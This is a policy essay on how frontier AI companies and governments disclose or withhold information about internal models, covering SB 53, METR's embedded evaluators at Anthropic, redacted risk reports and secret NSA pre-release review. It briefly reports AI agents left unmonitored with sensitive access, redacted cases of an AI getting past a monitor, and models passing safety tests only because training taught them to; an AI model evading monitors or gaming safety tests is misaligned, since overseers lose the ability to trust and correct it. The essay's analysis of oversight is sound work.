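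### What companies have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to companies that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish their approach to catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But they don't have to publish a report on a model until they make it available to others.

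The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to assess their most powerful models during development and to give the EU's AI Office a detailed report before putting one on the European market. These duties may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

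Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House on AI, disagree about a good deal, but they published a joint proposal in TIME in October 2024. They wanted companies to tell the public when a model still in development first shows a major new capability, and to publish the goals they train their models to follow and their reasons for thinking the models safe. They also called for legal protection for whistleblowers.

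| | Duties for a model used only inside the company | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish an approach to internal risks, and regularly summarise the assessments | The public gets the approach, and a state office gets the summaries |
| EU code | Possibly none, unless the company plans to put the model on the European market | The AI Office |
| Kokotajlo and Ball | Announce major new capabilities when they first appear | Everyone |

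SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, as long as they describe what they removed and why. California also exempts the summaries that companies send the state from its public records law. So state officials may learn about a danger that voters never hear of, and those officials depend on the company's account of it.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves gaps. A risk counts only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and the incident must happen in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An executive who used an internal model to outmanoeuvre a legislature might therefore not have to report anything.

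Some companies disclose more than they have to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered unreleased models as well as public ones. It revealed that on 15 July the company's most capable model was Model 2, which only its staff could use and which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Outsiders learned roughly how strong Model 2 was without learning how to build it.

The company also admitted to embarrassing mistakes. It had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had once left AI agents unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives the company credit for disclosing what it could have kept quiet, but notes that readers must assume it didn't leave out something worse.

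### Six outsiders at Anthropic

A company can also show its evidence to a few outsiders and let them publish their judgment. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was getting access much like an employee's. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, was commercially sensitive.

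The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive details.

METR had caught mistakes in Anthropic's risk reports before. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had summarised a staff survey in a way that counted a missing answer as a negative one. The survey was part of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion only because of other evidence, such as its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

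In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the internal version of the August report on METR's behalf. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough and less because of the company's safeguards or training. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its own AI was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

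Even an honest company can make its monitoring look better than it is when it edits a report for publication. Others could learn from an example of an AI getting past a monitor, so a careful editor has a good reason to remove it, but the monitor's successes stay in. METR partly corrected this by telling readers that the monitoring was weaker than it looked, without telling them how to get past it. This is probably the best evidence so far that outsiders can make people aware of a weakness without spreading dangerous know-how.

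METR did this work under terms that predated the October agreement. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted any of it but removed nothing. We can't tell from one review whether Anthropic would have done the same if METR had found that the risk was high.

### The evidence behind a redaction

In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to AP (2026), its main finding was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The study says that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

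METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether any findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly where the gaps are, though METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Even small differences between the public and private versions of a report can mislead readers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic wrote about research speed in the two versions of its August report. In the public version, Anthropic said research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was plausible the company had passed two overall. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated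 that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement may have been literally true, but it left out how close the figure was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

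Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, whereas accountants can check a company's books against shared rules. A model may also do well on a safety test only because its training taught it to pass. An assessor's verdict therefore depends heavily on how they interpret the evidence. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

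The objection that disclosure helps rivals is still serious. Evidence that a company has sped up its research may include the methods it used, and publishing those could shorten its lead. But rivals often know more than the public does, because employees move between companies. A redaction may therefore keep the public from learning something that a competitor has already heard from a new employee.

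### Several companies, one assessor

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. An assessor that wants to be invited back may find it hard to refuse a delay. Delays also matter more if AI is speeding up the research.

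With four assessors, one group's mistake or conflict of interest matters less. However, METR works at both companies. In a pilot earlier in the year, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it also studied the most capable internal models at Google and Meta. Few people outside government have probably seen as much of what the leading companies keep private. This access lets METR compare the companies' safety practices, which none of them can do alone.

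It also gives the companies a reason to be careful about what METR sees. Samuel Slater carried no drawings out of Derbyshire but remembered enough to build a mill. An assessor who learns how one company trains its models will still know it when visiting the next, even if a contract forbids passing it on.

### Who can dismiss the assessor?

A month before Anthropic's announcement, Amodei compared assessors like METR to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, while a bank can't send its supervisor away.

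SE Gyges also doubts that METR is independent. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

METR's published work is some evidence that it hasn't been captured by the companies it assesses. METR has said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, that Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker from the inside, and that Anthropic may have crossed its own warning threshold. A captured assessor would be unlikely to publish all three. But an assessor on friendly terms with a company can criticise it on small matters and still hesitate over a large one, and nobody has yet seen METR tell a company to stop using a model that the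 company badly wanted to use.

The company's power to dismiss the assessor is a harder problem. If a company ended the arrangement after a bad review, the public would notice and could draw its own conclusions, which gives METR some protection. But few people would notice if the company narrowed the next agreement a little. A law could make access compulsory and let someone other than the company choose the assessor. This would make the assessor more independent, but it would also give power to whoever chose the assessor.

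EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. A second team can use a repeatable test to check the first team's results if the company gives it access too.

### The voluntary review

Government review is harder for a company to dismiss. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework", under which companies would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow them back until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. An analysis on the legal website Lawfare called the result a licensing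 system in practice.

The public has learned little about how the framework operates. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

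VandeHei reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and occasionally slows their release. According to his article, the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and said it was unclear why officials kept it hidden.

He did not name his sources or the models. Two days later, according to Barrett, the NSA said it was not slowing AI, but it was responding to the dispute over its role in encryption research. The June withdrawal at least shows that the government can stop a release when it wants to.

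VandeHei called what he found "smart, proactive thinking". He argued that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models. A company racing its rivals may also miss or play down a danger that an agency with no product to sell would take seriously.

### A check that nobody else can see

Without this review, a company's leaders could decide by themselves when to release a dangerous model. Through the review, the NSA learns what the model can do and may be able to stop them. Weber described rulers who used one expert to keep another in check, and the review limits companies in a similar way. But Weber's rulers could hear both experts, whereas most voters, and perhaps most of Congress, do not know about the model. Power has spread from the company to the government, but the public has gained very little.

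The NSA also benefits, because a model that is good at hacking could help it with spying as well as defence. If the agency gets access to every company's unreleased models, it will know more about the frontier than any single company. A president who controlled the agency might use that knowledge, or delay the models of a company that had refused a favour. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but if the review stays secret, outsiders will find it hard to tell.

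A formal system would at least give companies a way to object. Mark and Scher think American courts would probably let the government require approval before a model is released, with procedures that protect companies from unfair decisions. But they think Congress would have to pass a law first, and that rule-making might be too slow for AI. Classifying research papers would be much harder to defend in court, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Officials can avoid these difficulties by asking a company privately. The company then has no published decision to challenge, and may not want to fight an agency that will review its next model.

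The government has good reasons to keep some of this confidential. If the NSA announced that it had stopped a named model because it could design a dangerous virus, foreign spies would know which weights to steal. Companies might also show officials less if they expected it to become public. Neither reason justifies hiding the rules or the fact that the government has rejected some models.

The US government could publish how many models it has reviewed, how many it has delayed and for how long, without revealing anything about how to build one. It already does something similar for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves spying on suspected foreign agents in the United States. The court hears its cases in secret, but a public report each year lists how many applications its judges approved, changed and turned down.
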